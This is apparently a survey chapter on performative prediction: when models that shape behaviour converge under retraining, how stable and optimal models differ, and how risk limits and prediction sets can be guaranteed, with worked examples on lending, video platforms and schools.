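Hidden causes do more damage if they also affect the features that people change. Suppose half of all drivers are cautious, and 80 per cent of the cautious drivers already have an emergency braking system, compared with 20 per cent of the others. Cautious drivers file claims at a rate of 5 per cent without the system and 3 per cent with it, and the others at 15 and 13 per cent. In the insurer's data, drivers with the system claim 5 per cent of the time and drivers without it 13 per cent. If the insurer offers a discount and everyone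 installs the system, the claim rate will be 8 per cent instead of the 5 per cent the insurer expected, even though the system does prevent claims.

Here the braking system is a cause of the outcome, but the relation between the two still changes. Kühne and colleagues note that in a graph where followers can change a cause that shares a hidden cause with the outcome, no set of recorded variables blocks every path from the intervention to the outcome. The invariance guarantee therefore does not apply. Randomly offering the system free to some drivers would reveal its true effect of two points, which cannot be recovered from the old claims data.

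Some hidden variables are harmless. Kühne and colleagues also ran an experiment in a light tunnel, a computer-controlled box with a lamp and several sensors. The leader predicted whether an infrared reading would exceed a threshold, and the follower tried to lower the prediction by choosing among up to 49 settings that affected the third pair of sensors. According to the partial causal graph published with the device, the leader should have used only the lamp settings, but statistical tests contradicted that graph, possibly because background light affects all the sensors.

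A method that compared data from three environments, without using the graph, selected the lamp settings and the second pair of sensors. Once the follower could choose from at least a tenth of the settings, this method and a rule given the same variables tied for the lowest error. The follower could lower the prediction substantially only when the rule used every sensor. The method succeeded even though the graph was wrong, but its training environments varied the same sensors that the follower later manipulated. Passing an invariance test offers less protection when followers respond in ways that the training environments did not cover.

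For example, website owners could once list keywords in a part of the page that visitors don't see, and Google used them to rank the page. Owners filled the lists with popular but irrelevant terms, and Google stopped using them for ranking. In the linear simulation above, suppose followers also learn to shift the effect they previously couldn't change. With shifts of up to 1, the error of the stable-blanket rule rises from 0.083 to 0.243, while the error of the cause-only rule stays at 0.160. A rule that uses effects of the outcome therefore relies on nobody finding a way to change them.

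Followers may also start to act on information they previously ignored. The stable blanket stays the same if they use information available before they act, such as a scan result they read before filling in the questionnaire. Kühne and colleagues consider this assumption less realistic when people change one feature, see how the system reacts, and then change another.

### Models built on preferences and technology

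Predicting how often people step out, or how much they save, requires a model of their choices. Economists responded to the Lucas critique by looking for invariance in what people want and what is physically possible. Their standard tool is the dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) model. Households in the model choose how much to work and spend, firms choose what to produce, and everyone forms expectations about the future, including the central bank's policy. The parameters describing preferences and technology stay the same when the policy rule changes, so the economist puts in the new rule and solves the model again to predict how everyone will behave.

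*DSGE as a Structured World Model* (Xu, 2026) treats dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models as world models and compares them with neural networks. A DSGE model must be solved again when the policy changes because households and firms look ahead. If the central bank promises to fight inflation harder, investment can change today even if the current interest rate does not.

Xu trained networks to predict the next state of each of eight simulated economies, then tested them after a change in the policy rule. A second set of networks trained on the same amount of data, but drawn from several policy rules and from rare, severe shocks. The table gives a transformer's errors, scaled by how much each variable normally varies. Across all the networks in the first economy, errors under the old rule were between about 0.004 and 0.08.

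| Simulated economy | Change in policy | Trained on the old rule | Trained on several rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic economy, 11 variables | Higher, more persistent public spending | 2.91 | 0.30 |
| Economy with new firms entering | Lower cost of starting a firm | 15.11 | 0.30 |
| Economy with slow-moving prices | Stronger reaction to inflation | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Two countries | Interest rates respond to the exchange rate | 0.18 | 0.18 |
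| European Central Bank model, 230 variables | Stronger reaction to inflation | 0.16 | 0.25 |

Networks trained under the old rule made large errors when the new rule moved the economy far from its old states. For example, a lower cost of starting a firm raised the number of firms from about 8.7 to 12.4, a range that was rare in the training data. When the new rule kept the economy near its old states, the errors were small even without broader training, which helped little or made things worse. The large errors therefore reflect both unfamiliar states and changed behaviour, and the benchmark does not separate the two.

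A structural model can simulate data for policies that nobody has tried. But in this benchmark the DSGE model also produces the test data, so its predictions are right by construction. Xu points out that if the real economy differs from the model, the synthetic data can be confidently wrong. The broad training data also covered the policy changes in the test, and Xu did not compare it with equally broad data from a source without economic theory. Approximating the theory can also reduce accuracy. A linear approximation of the basic economy had an error of about 0.80 after severe shocks, compared with 0.37 for a simple neural network trained only on normal conditions.

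A model built on preferences can also be unstable. In Estrella and Fuhrer's tests, the models that broke in 1979 were the ones with explicit expectations. Preferences may have changed, or the models may have described expectations badly.

Preferences may also respond to the policy. Xu calls the assumption that preferences don't depend on the policy rule the decisive structural one, and the benchmark builds it into every economy. Yet in Lee and colleagues' insurance experiment, most drivers kept some of their gentler driving as a habit after the monitoring stopped. A model that attributed their caution only to the consequences of being caught would have predicted that they would go back fully to their old driving.

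The same could happen at the crossing. If years of courteous cars make people less patient, the 0.6 in the formula for stepping out, 0.1 + 0.6*q*, might rise to 0.8. The stepping-out rate would then be 0.82, not the 0.64 that a model with fixed preferences predicts. The company could add impatience to the model as a variable, but it would still lack data on people who have lived with courteous cars.

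## Stable points and what their data can show

A company that cannot model how people will respond can still retrain after each response until the model stops changing. At this stable point, the model's forecasts match what happens. That match doesn't show how people would respond to a different model, because very different environments can produce the same data at the same stable point but different data as soon as the company deploys anything else.

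### Forecasts that come true after publication

Morgenstern thought that a published economic forecast would invalidate itself. Grunberg and Modigliani, who studied prices, replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954), and Herbert Simon, who studied election polls, replied the same year. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which don't affect the outcome because nobody concerned sees them, from public ones, which can. They asked when a public forecast can still come true.

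Suppose a candidate is heading for 58 per cent of the vote, and some voters switch to whoever seems to be losing. If a newspaper publishes the forecast *P*, the candidate's share becomes *R*(*P*) = 0.58 − 0.2(*P* − 0.5). Publishing 58 per cent lowers the share to 56.4 per cent, so the forecast is wrong. A forecast of 56.7 per cent would be accurate, because the share would then be 56.7 per cent.

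Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a pencil and a square to illustrate why such a forecast exists whenever *R* is continuous. The forecast runs along the bottom of the square from 0 to 1 and the outcome runs up the side, so the two are equal on the diagonal. The curve *R* starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. A pencil that draws the curve without leaving the paper or the square must meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem gives the same result for several forecasts at once.

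This proves that a correct public forecast exists, but the newspaper still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster has to know *R*, including how far people will believe the forecast. If only half as many voters switch, the correct forecast is 57.3 per cent instead of 56.7. There can also be several correct forecasts. When depositors withdraw their money because they expect others to, a forecast that the bank will fail comes true if they believe it, and so does a forecast that it will survive. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a general model of exchange under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it uses a very narrow class of data.

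Continuity can also fail, because many institutions act on a threshold. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that can be applied to a school. Suppose the school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50 per cent, and that students always graduate with help and never without it. If the school predicts 0, everyone gets help and graduates. Retraining then gives a prediction of 1, so nobody gets help and nobody graduates, and the next prediction is 0 again. No prediction comes true, because *R* drops from 1 to 0 at 50 per cent without meeting the diagonal.

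In this example, the prediction with the lowest squared error is exactly 50 per cent, at which nobody gets help and every student fails. At 49 per cent every student would graduate, but the error would be slightly higher (0.260 against 0.250). Performative risk measures how well a model predicts, but a school also cares about whether its students graduate.

### Stable and optimal models

An election happens once, but a platform or a lender makes forecasts all the time, so it can search for a stable model by retraining even if it doesn't know *R*. In the notation of the distribution map, a model is performatively stable if

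*θ*_PS = arg min over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*_PS),

and performatively optimal if

*θ*_PO = arg min over *θ* of E[*ℓ*(*z*; *θ*)], with *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*).

A model is stable if no alternative performs better on the data that the stable model produces, whereas optimality requires evaluating each alternative on the data that it would itself produce.

The distinction hardly mattered in 1954, since a forecast that comes true exactly has no error left to reduce. A machine learning model usually keeps some error even when it is the best available, and some deployments make people easier to predict than others. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate the two effects. If *φ* is the current model and *θ* a candidate, then

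PR(*θ*) = Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*)) + [Risk(*θ*, *D*(*θ*)) − Risk(*θ*, *D*(*φ*))],

where Risk(*θ*, *D*) is the expected loss of *θ* on data from *D*. They call reducing the term before the brackets learning, and reducing the term in brackets steering. A company can estimate the learning term from data it already has, but the steering term needs data from *D*(*θ*).

Retraining reduces only the learning term. *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction* (Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the biased coin, recast as a loan example. With the same numbers as before, the squared error is 0.2006 at the stable model and 0.2000 at the optimal one. Retraining can reach only the stable model because it uses the shifted data without information about how the data would shift after another deployment. The difference in error is tiny here but can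 be larger in other cases.

### When retraining converges

The main theorem, from Perdomo and colleagues, needs three conditions. The loss is *γ*-strongly convex, which means that its slope, as the model's parameters change, rises by at least *γ* per unit. It is also *β*-smooth, so that this slope changes by at most *β* when a data point moves by one unit. And the distribution map is *ε*-sensitive. If *ε* < *γ*/*β*, there is exactly one stable model, and after *k* rounds of retraining from *θ*₀

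‖*θ*_*k* − *θ*_PS‖ ≤ (*εβ*/*γ*)^*k* ‖*θ*₀ − *θ*_PS‖.

The proof compares two deployed models that are a distance *r* apart. Their data differ by at most *εr* in earth mover's distance, so the slope of the expected loss at any point differs by at most *βεr* between the two datasets. Retraining on one dataset picks the model where the slope is zero, so the slope at that model on the other dataset is at most *βεr*. Since the slope changes by at least *γ* per unit of distance, the minimum on the other dataset is at most *βεr*/*γ* away. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between any two starting models by at most *εβ*/*γ*. When this ratio is below 1, repeated retraining converges to the same model from any starting point, by Banach's fixed-point theorem.

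Retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is missing. For example, if the loss is linear in *θ*, its minimum is always at an edge of the allowed range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the opposite edge. Perdomo and colleagues construct such a case, in which retraining alternates between *θ* = 1 and *θ* = −1 forever, however weak the response is.

When the ratio is above 1, a stable model still exists if the loss is convex and continuous and the range of parameters is closed and bounded, but it may be hard to find. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that finding one becomes PPAD-complete when the ratio exceeds 1 by an amount that shrinks with the required precision. This makes it as hard as computing Nash equilibria in general games, for which nobody knows an efficient method.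 The result holds even for squared loss and a linear response. They also prove that any method needs exponentially many rounds of fitting in the worst case. A developer could push the ratio below 1 by adding a penalty to the loss, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful stable models.

### Checking a model on its own data

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a test that follows from the definition of stability. The company collects data while its model is in use and fits the best model to those data. If the deployed model does as well on them, it is stable. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is a property of a single model, whereas certifying optimality requires knowing how every other model would perform on the data its own deployment would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable point to an echo chamber, where nothing one hears challenges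 one's beliefs.

The test also needs outcomes for everybody, which many decision-makers don't have. In the earlier lending example, with a cutoff of 0.9, applicants who score between 0.6 and 0.7 stay where they are, and lending to them would be profitable because they would repay 65 per cent of the time. The lender rejects them, so its repayment records contain no evidence against the cutoff. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that retraining only on observed outcomes can distort the process and undermine the convergence guarantee. If the lender can put a confidence interval on the repayment rate of the people it rejects, retraining against the worst case in that interval stays within a bounded distance of the true stable model.

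### Three environments with the same data

Suppose a video platform forecasts the probability *θ* that a visitor will click on a video, and displays the video more prominently when the forecast is higher. The visitor clicks with probability *a* + *bθ*, where *a* does not depend on the forecast and *b* is how strongly the forecast affects clicks. Three possibilities are *a* = 0.5 with *b* = 0, *a* = 0.3 with *b* = 0.4, and *a* = 0.2 with *b* = 0.6.

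A forecast of 0.5 is stable in all three cases, because 0.5 + 0 × 0.5, 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 and 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 all equal 0.5. While the platform uses that forecast, half of the visitors click, regardless of which case is real. Data from a million visits would give the click rate to within about a tenth of a percentage point but leave *b* completely unknown.

If people click with probability *p*, the expected squared error of the forecast is *p*(1 − *θ*)² + (1 − *p*)*θ*² = *p* − 2*pθ* + *θ*². Substituting *p* = *a* + *bθ* gives the performative risk:

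PR(*θ*) = *a* + (*b* − 2*a*)*θ* + (1 − 2*b*)*θ*².

| *a* | *b* | Click rate at *θ* = 0.5 | Click rate at *θ* = 0.6 | Squared error at *θ* = 0.5 | Squared error at *θ* = 0.6 | Squared error at *θ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.500 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.300 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.250 | 0.248 | 0.200 |

An analyst who has only the data from the stable forecast of 0.5 would predict errors of 0.260 at *θ* = 0.6 and 0.500 at *θ* = 1. These predictions are correct if there is no feedback. With *b* = 0.4 they are too high, but 0.5 is still the best forecast. With *b* = 0.6 the stable forecast is the worst one, and the error falls in both directions, to 0.2 at *θ* = 0 and *θ* = 1.

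Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that this can happen in general, and that the gap between the stable and the optimal model can be arbitrarily large. Retraining converges if *ε* is below *γ*/*β*, but the performative risk is guaranteed to be convex only if *ε* is at most *γ*/(2*β*) and the data shift in a way that meets a further condition. For a single forecast with squared loss, *γ* and *β* are both 2 and *ε* is the size of *b*, so the thresholds are 1 and 0.5. With *b* = 0.6, which lies between them, retraining converges to the platform's worst forecast.

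Perdomo and colleagues showed that stable and optimal models lie within 2*L*ε/*γ* of each other, where *L* limits how fast the loss changes as the data move. In an example that Miller and colleagues construct, however, this bound is so wide that it does not rule out any model.

The improvement at *b* = 0.6 comes entirely from steering visitors. A forecast of 1 puts the video at the top of the page, where 80 per cent of visitors click, and a forecast of 0 buries it, where only 20 per cent do. Either forecast is 20 points off, but visitors are more predictable than when half of them clicked. The platform can do better still by separating the forecast that people respond to from the one it relies on, a practice that Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues study. If it places the video as though the forecast were 1 and privately forecasts 0.8, its error falls to 0.16, though the video is no better for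 the people who watch it.

The three environments are among many that fit the data at 0.5, since any *b* between −1 and 1 fits if *a* = 0.5(1 − *b*). Negative values of *b* describe self-defeating forecasts, like those of the traffic service.

A long run without surprises at a stable point is weak evidence that feedback is small. In the formula of Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, the extra loss from ignoring feedback is also zero when the old and new predictions agree, as they do by definition at a stable point.

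### How many cases it takes to tell them apart

To learn *b*, the platform has to vary its forecast. Suppose it gives half of its visitors the usual forecast of 0.5 and the other half a different one, and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting the feedback in a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. The table shows how many visitors it needs in each half to distinguish *b* = 0.4 from no feedback, and how many it needs to show that *b* is above 0.5 when *b* is 0.6. The stable forecast changes from best to worst at *b* = 0.5.

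| Forecasts compared | Distinguish *b* = 0.4 from 0 | Show that *b* = 0.6 is above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 245,000 | 3,900,000 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 2,450 | 39,000 |
| 0.50 and 1.00 | 90 | 1,300 |

Measuring the effect of a forecast change one-tenth as large takes a hundred times as many visitors, because the difference in click rates also shrinks tenfold and sampling error falls only with the square root of the sample size. A company that varies its forecasts by a percentage point may need years of traffic to learn what a company making much larger changes learns in an afternoon.

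Large changes in the forecast increase the error more when the feedback is weak. If *b* is 0, a forecast of 1 doubles the squared error from 0.25 to 0.5. A video platform can tolerate that for 90 visitors. The numbers are also valid only if visitors in one half do not influence those in the other.

### What the steps of retraining reveal

Repeated retraining moves the forecast towards the stable point. Suppose *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.4, which puts the stable point at 0.5, and the platform starts with a forecast of 0.9. Then 66 per cent of visitors click, so the next forecast is 0.66, followed by 0.564, 0.526 and 0.510. A company that stopped after one round would have a good estimate of the click rate under its first forecast but a poor estimate of the stable point. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) finds that confidence intervals built this way often miss the stable point.

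Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, shows that two successive steps are enough to recover the feedback. The first step was 0.66 − 0.9 = −0.24 and the next was 0.564 − 0.66 = −0.096. Subtracting one round's equation from the next removes *a*, so each step is *b* times the one before:

*b* = (−0.096)/(−0.24) = 0.4.

Then *a* = 0.66 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.3, and the stable forecast is *a*/(1 − *b*) = 0.5. The platform can deploy this forecast without further retraining. Knowing *a* and *b*, it can also calculate the performative risk of every forecast, and so decide whether to use the stable one. Hardt's general version covers models with many features and feedback that differs between kinds of cases, as long as the response is linear in the prediction.

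The calculation divides by a step, so it fails as the steps approach zero. If each round has 10,000 visitors, the first two steps estimate *b* with a standard error of about 0.03. The standard error rises to 0.07 for the second and third steps, 0.18 for the third and fourth, and 0.46 for the fourth and fifth, which is too imprecise to distinguish a *b* of 0.4 from 0. A company therefore needs the records from the early, badly calibrated rounds, which are the ones it is most likely to have thrown away.

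Each round still provides some information, because sampling error makes the refitted forecast vary slightly around 0.5, and if there is feedback, the next round's click rate follows that variation. About 50 rounds would distinguish *b* = 0.4 from 0. More visitors per round would not reduce the number of rounds needed, because they shrink the variation in the forecast as much as they shrink the noise in the response.

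Outside drift makes the calculation unreliable in either case. Suppose there is no feedback and a video is going out of fashion, so 66 per cent of visitors click in the first round, 56.4 per cent in the second and 52.6 per cent in the third. Retraining produces the same sequence of forecasts as before, so Hardt's formula gives *b* = 0.4, although the true value is 0.

Now suppose the feedback is real, with *b* = 0.4, but *a* also falls by 0.02 per round. Successive pairs of steps give estimates of 0.48, 0.57, 0.70 and 0.83. Under a steady trend the steps approach a constant size, so the estimate approaches 1 whatever *b* is. Hardt derives the general equation, in which each step contains the changes in *a* and *b* as well as the feedback, and concludes that the ratio of steps no longer isolates *b* without further assumptions about how *a* and *b* change. Showing two forecasts to different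 visitors in the same week avoids the problem, because the drift affects both groups.

With drift, each period also has its own stable point. Lee and Zrnic prove that if the feedback is weak enough, retraining's total excess loss relative to these points is at most a constant times the initial distance plus the total distance the stable point moves. In the example with falling *a*, the stable forecast drops by 0.033 per round, and the retrained forecast eventually trails it by about 0.056 for as long as the decline lasts. The model can therefore fail the stability test every week even though retraining is working as well as it can.

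### What retraining settles on

When feedback is strong, a platform might worry that retraining only amplifies its own first guesses. Hardt argues that it instead settles on whatever part of the outcome does not depend on the model, which the paper calls the stable signal. Let *f**(*x*) be the quality of video *x*, and let the average watch time be *αf**(*x*) + *βf*(*x*) when the platform predicts *f*(*x*). With squared loss and a penalty *δ* on large predictions, retraining gives

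*f*_new = (*αf** + *βf*_old)/(1 + *δ*).

Each round multiplies the influence of the starting point by *β*/(1 + *δ*). With *α* = 0.1, *β* = 0.9 and no penalty, the predictions still converge to *f**, even though nine tenths of the weight is on the platform's own prediction.

For example, suppose one video deserves 8 minutes and another 4, but the platform starts by predicting 2 and 9. Each prediction's gap from the correct value shrinks by 10 per cent per round. After ten rounds the predictions are 5.9 and 5.7, so the better video now ranks just ahead. If *β* is above 1, predictions grow without limit unless the platform adds a penalty *δ* larger than *β* − 1. With *β* = 1.5 and *δ* = 1, they settle at 1.6 and 0.8 minutes, which are much too low but in the right order. For rankings, where only the order matters, Hardt shows that rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each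 round also works, however strong the positive feedback.

The stable predictions are sure to rank videos in the right order only if the feedback is equally strong for every video. Suppose one video would get 3 minutes without any help from the platform and another 2, and *β* is 0.2 for the first and 0.6 for the second, perhaps because the second video's thumbnail works well at the top of a page. The stable predictions are 3/0.8 = 3.75 and 2/0.4 = 5 minutes, so the platform permanently ranks the worse video higher. Hardt's paper includes this case and notes that the stable point then need not lie in the direction of the signal. A penalty above 0.4 would weaken the feedback enough to restore the right order here, but the platform would have to know both values of *β* to choose it.

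The data at a stable point do not show how long people would watch a video without the platform's push. A stable prediction of 5 minutes is consistent with a video that people would watch for 5 minutes anyway, and also with one that they would watch for 2 minutes without the push.

Hardt applies the same mathematics to language models trained partly on text from earlier models. If a tenth of each new training set is real text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap to the real distribution shrinks by 10 per cent per round. If developers instead add data in the same mix to a pool and never discard any, the gap eventually shrinks only like *t*^(−0.1) after *t* rounds, so the total number of rounds must grow about a thousandfold to halve it. Both results assume that each model learns its training distribution perfectly.

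### Randomizing between models

The school with a 50 per cent threshold has no stable prediction, and retraining on the latest data swings between 0 and 1. If it starts from 0 and instead fits each new prediction to all the data collected so far, the predictions are 0, 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5, 0.40, 0.5 and 0.43, and they gradually settle near the threshold. The students get help in about half of the rounds.

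*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* explains why this works. It calls a probability distribution over models a stable mixture if no single model would have had a lower expected loss on the data the mixture produced. Alternating between 0.49 and 0.50 is nearly stable because its average squared error is 0.255, and the best fixed prediction on the same data, 0.5, would have had an error of 0.250.

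The paper proves that every no-regret algorithm, meaning a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best single model in hindsight, leads to a stable mixture. Gradient descent is one such algorithm under standard conditions. If the total excess loss after *T* rounds is Regret(*T*), choosing at random among the *T* deployed models is stable to within Regret(*T*)/*T*. The proof assumes nothing about how people respond, so it covers thresholds and strong feedback. The hardness result of Anagnostides and colleagues does not apply, because it concerns single models.

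The drawback is the large number of deployments required. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* notes that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but deploy a new model only a few dozen times a year. Its method needs about *d* log(1/*ε*) deployments, where *d* is the number of model parameters and *ε* is the permitted shortfall (here a measure of accuracy, not of sensitivity). Tightening the shortfall from a thousandth to a millionth doubles that number. With the no-regret approach, the same change multiplies the deployments by roughly a thousand for squared loss and by a million for convex losses in general. The paper also proves that, when high accuracy is required, no method can do much better than its own against the worst possible response.

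A company may not want to run dozens of models at once, since people in identical situations would then get different decisions at random. The same paper shows that if the ratio *εβ*/*γ*, where *ε* is again the sensitivity, is at most 1, the company can average the parameters of the models in a slightly stronger kind of stable mixture to get a single stable model. This holds even when the ratio is exactly 1, where ordinary retraining can fail to converge.

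A company can learn more about the response from a mixture than from a single stable model, if the mixture's models provoke different reactions. The school that alternates between 0.49 and 0.50 sees students graduate under one prediction and fail under the other, so it can work out that helping everyone would let everyone graduate. But a stable mixture does not have to include different models. On the video platform, always forecasting 0.5 satisfies the definition of a stable mixture for each of the three values of *b*.

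## Guarantees that allow for the response

A stable model is the best choice on the data it produces, but its error on those data may still be too high. A regulator usually wants a limit, such as a maximum share of bad loans or accidents, that holds after people have responded. Researchers have proved such limits for lending thresholds, prediction sets, estimates of the stable model and controllers that act repeatedly. All the proofs need an upper bound on how fast the response changes the data, or the mechanism, as the deployed policy changes.

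### Relaxing a threshold in steps

In *Performative Risk Control*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) study a bank that approves some credit applications automatically and sends the rest to human reviewers. A model predicts how likely each applicant is to fall seriously behind on payments, and the bank automatically approves the application if that probability is at most 1 − *λ*. At *λ* = 1, practically every application goes to a reviewer. Lowering *λ* reduces the reviewers' work but lets more bad loans through. The risk is the share of all applicants who are approved automatically and then fall seriously behind, and the bank wants to keep it to at most *α*.

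The bank starts at *λ* = 1 and lowers the threshold in rounds. In each round it collects data while the current threshold *λ*_old is in use, then moves to the lowest *λ* that satisfies

*R̂*(*λ*_old, *λ*) + *c* + *τ*(*λ*_old − *λ*) ≤ *α*.

The first term is the risk that *λ* would have had on the current data. The second allows for sampling error. The third allows for the response and grows with the size of the step. Li and colleagues assume that when the threshold changes by one unit, the response alone changes the average loss by at most *γ*. The bank has to choose a *τ* of at least *γ*.

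Suppose the limit is 30 per cent, the current threshold is 0.60 and the current risk is 10 per cent. On the current data, each 0.01 reduction in the threshold adds half a percentage point of risk. The bank allows 4 points for sampling error, roughly the margin needed with 2,000 applicants if the guarantee has to cover a hundred rounds, and sets *τ* = 1.5. A step of size *d* then has to satisfy 0.10 + 0.5*d* + 0.04 + 1.5*d* ≤ 0.30, so the largest step is 0.08 and the new threshold is 0.52. Without the 1.5*d* term, the bank would have lowered the threshold to 0.28. If the response had added 1.5 per unit, the risk at 0.28 would have been 74 per cent.

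If people respond only a third as strongly as the margin allows, the risk at 0.52 settles at 18 per cent. The bank collects new data and moves to 0.48, then 0.46, then 0.45, where the risk is 25 per cent. With *τ* = 3, it would need nine rounds instead of four to get this close to 26 per cent, the limit after allowing for sampling error. A generous margin therefore requires more deployments, and the bank stops when the next step would be too small to justify another deployment.

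Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the bank chooses in advance, the risk stays within the limit at every round, both on the old data and after people have responded. If the old population gives way to the new one gradually, the risk in between is an average of the two, so it also stays within the limit. But the guarantee requires each round's data to come from people who have finished responding. Suppose the response is as strong as the margin allows, so that the risk at a threshold of 0.52 would eventually reach 26 per cent, and the bank recalibrates after a month, when only a quarter of the response has happened. It measures a risk of 17 per cent, lowers the threshold to 0.475, and ends up with a risk of 35 per cent.

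Li and colleagues tested the method on a public credit data set with equal numbers of good and bad borrowers. They simulated applicants who could lower their predicted risk by 0.3 when that was enough for automatic approval, and calculated that *γ* is at most 1.38 for this response. With a limit of 30 per cent and 2,000 applicants per round, a *τ* of 1 or 2 almost always gave a final risk between 21.8 and 30 per cent. No more than a tenth of the runs ended outside that range until *τ* was lowered to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2. The bound on *γ* was therefore cautious, but the researchers could calculate it only because they had programmed the response themselves. They note that *γ* is typically unknown and suggest choosing *τ* from knowledge of the problem.

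It is harder to guarantee a limit on the average of the largest 10 per cent of losses, because *τ* has to be ten times *γ* and the experiment needed 10,000 applicants per round.

### Prediction sets near a stable point

A decision-maker may want a reliable statement of each prediction's uncertainty rather than a limit on a loss. Conformal prediction provides this by giving a set of possible outcomes. The company scores how surprising each outcome in a calibration sample was, given the model's prediction, and finds the level that 90 per cent of the scores fall below. For a new case, the set contains every outcome whose score is below that level. If the new case comes from the same distribution as the calibration sample, the set contains the true outcome at least 90 per cent of the time.

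Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, ask what happens to this coverage when the company calibrates near a stable model and then continues to it. They measure the response by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The distribution map is *L*-sensitive in this sense if

TV(*D*(*f*), *D*(*g*)) ≤ *L* · *d*(*f*, *g*)

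for all models *f* and *g*, where *d* is the distance between them. "The set contains the true outcome" is an event, so its probability can differ between *D*(*f*) and *D*(*g*) by no more than the total variation. A company that calibrates on fresh data from a model within *ε* of the stable one therefore keeps a coverage of at least 1 − *α* − *Lε* at the stable point, where *α* is the permitted rate of misses. For example, with *L* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.02, a target of 90 per cent becomes a guarantee of 89.

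If the company stops retraining and keeps the model it calibrated, coverage stays at 90 per cent whatever *L* is, as long as people have finished responding to that model and do not change their behaviour when the company publishes the sets. The limits on *L* matter to a company that wants to promise coverage at a stable point it has not reached.

The company needs more data to reach the stable point accurately when feedback is stronger. On the video platform, visitors click with probability *a* + *bθ* when the forecast is *θ*, so the stable forecast is *a*/(1 − *b*). Here *L* is the size of *b*. Suppose *b* is 0.9. If *a* is 0.05, the stable forecast is 0.5, and if *a* is 0.06, it is 0.6. The click rates in the two cases differ by one percentage point at any given forecast, but the stable forecasts differ by ten. An error in *a* is therefore multiplied by 1/(1 − *L*) in the stable forecast.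 Sampling error falls with the square root of the sample size, so the amount of data needed grows by the square of that factor.

| *L* | Error in the stable forecast per unit of error in *a* | Data needed, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 11 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100 |

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no method that gives informative sets can improve on this 1/(1 − *L*)² factor in the worst case, apart from constant and logarithmic factors. Their retraining method, which averages the later models, achieves it if the loss is smooth and strongly convex. A simpler method that does not need those assumptions may require up to 1/(1 − *L*)³ times the data needed without feedback, or 1,000 times at *L* = 0.9. In simulations with *L* between 0 and 0.7, the number of cases needed was close to 107/(1 − *L*)² + 97. This formula gives 204 cases without feedback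 and 1,286 at *L* = 0.7. The increase is about sixfold rather than elevenfold because the 97 cases do not depend on feedback.

When *L* is 1 or more, they prove that no method can guarantee coverage at the stable point in every such environment unless it sometimes returns a useless set of every possible outcome. Suppose the click rate is 0.001 above the forecast in one environment, up to a maximum of 0.999, and 0.001 below it in another, down to a minimum of 0.001. The only stable forecasts are 0.999 in the first and 0.001 in the second, so the correct set is "click" in one and "no click" in the other. Yet at any forecast the two click rates differ by at most 0.002. However much data a method has, the environments are indistinguishable if the gap is small enough. Retraining from a forecast of 0.5 would eventually reach the right answer, but would take about 500 rounds.

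This is a worst case, and a particular environment with a large *L* may be harmless. The threshold of 1 also depends on the units of *d*. If a lender records its cutoff on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, *L* becomes a hundred times smaller although nothing about the applicants has changed. Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating *L* in pilot deployments and weakening the feedback if *L* is at least 1. This is clear for a probability forecast, where the model and outcome share a scale, but for a credit cutoff someone must first choose the unit.

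### Confidence intervals for the stable model

An analyst may want a confidence interval for the stable value of a model parameter that people care about for its own sake, such as a tax rate or a credit cutoff. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* shows why the usual interval can be too narrow even after many rounds of retraining. Each round's estimate has sampling error, and deploying the estimate lets that error affect the next round's data, so part of it carries over into the next estimate.

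With a single parameter, let *g* be the change in the next estimate per unit of change in the deployed one, and *s*² the variance from one round's sampling. The total variance *v* then follows

*v*_next = *g*²*v* + *s*²,

and it settles at *s*²/(1 − *g*²). The general version replaces *g* with a matrix. An analyst who looks only at the latest round uses *s*² and ignores the rest. With *g* = 0.4, the correct interval is 9 per cent wider than the one-round interval. With *g* = 0.57, it is 22 per cent wider, so an interval with a nominal coverage of 95 per cent should cover only about 89.

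The simulation results match this calculation. The simulations model a lending market in which higher predicted default rates raise interest rates and drive away the safer borrowers. The table shows how often nominal 95 per cent intervals contained the right value in 10,000 repetitions. The "noiseless value" is what retraining with unlimited data would have produced in the same round.

| Method | Mild feedback (*g* ≈ 0.01), stable value | Strong feedback (*g* ≈ 0.57), noiseless value | Strong feedback, stable value |
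|---|---|---|---|
| One round, no retraining | 81.98% | – | 4.43% |
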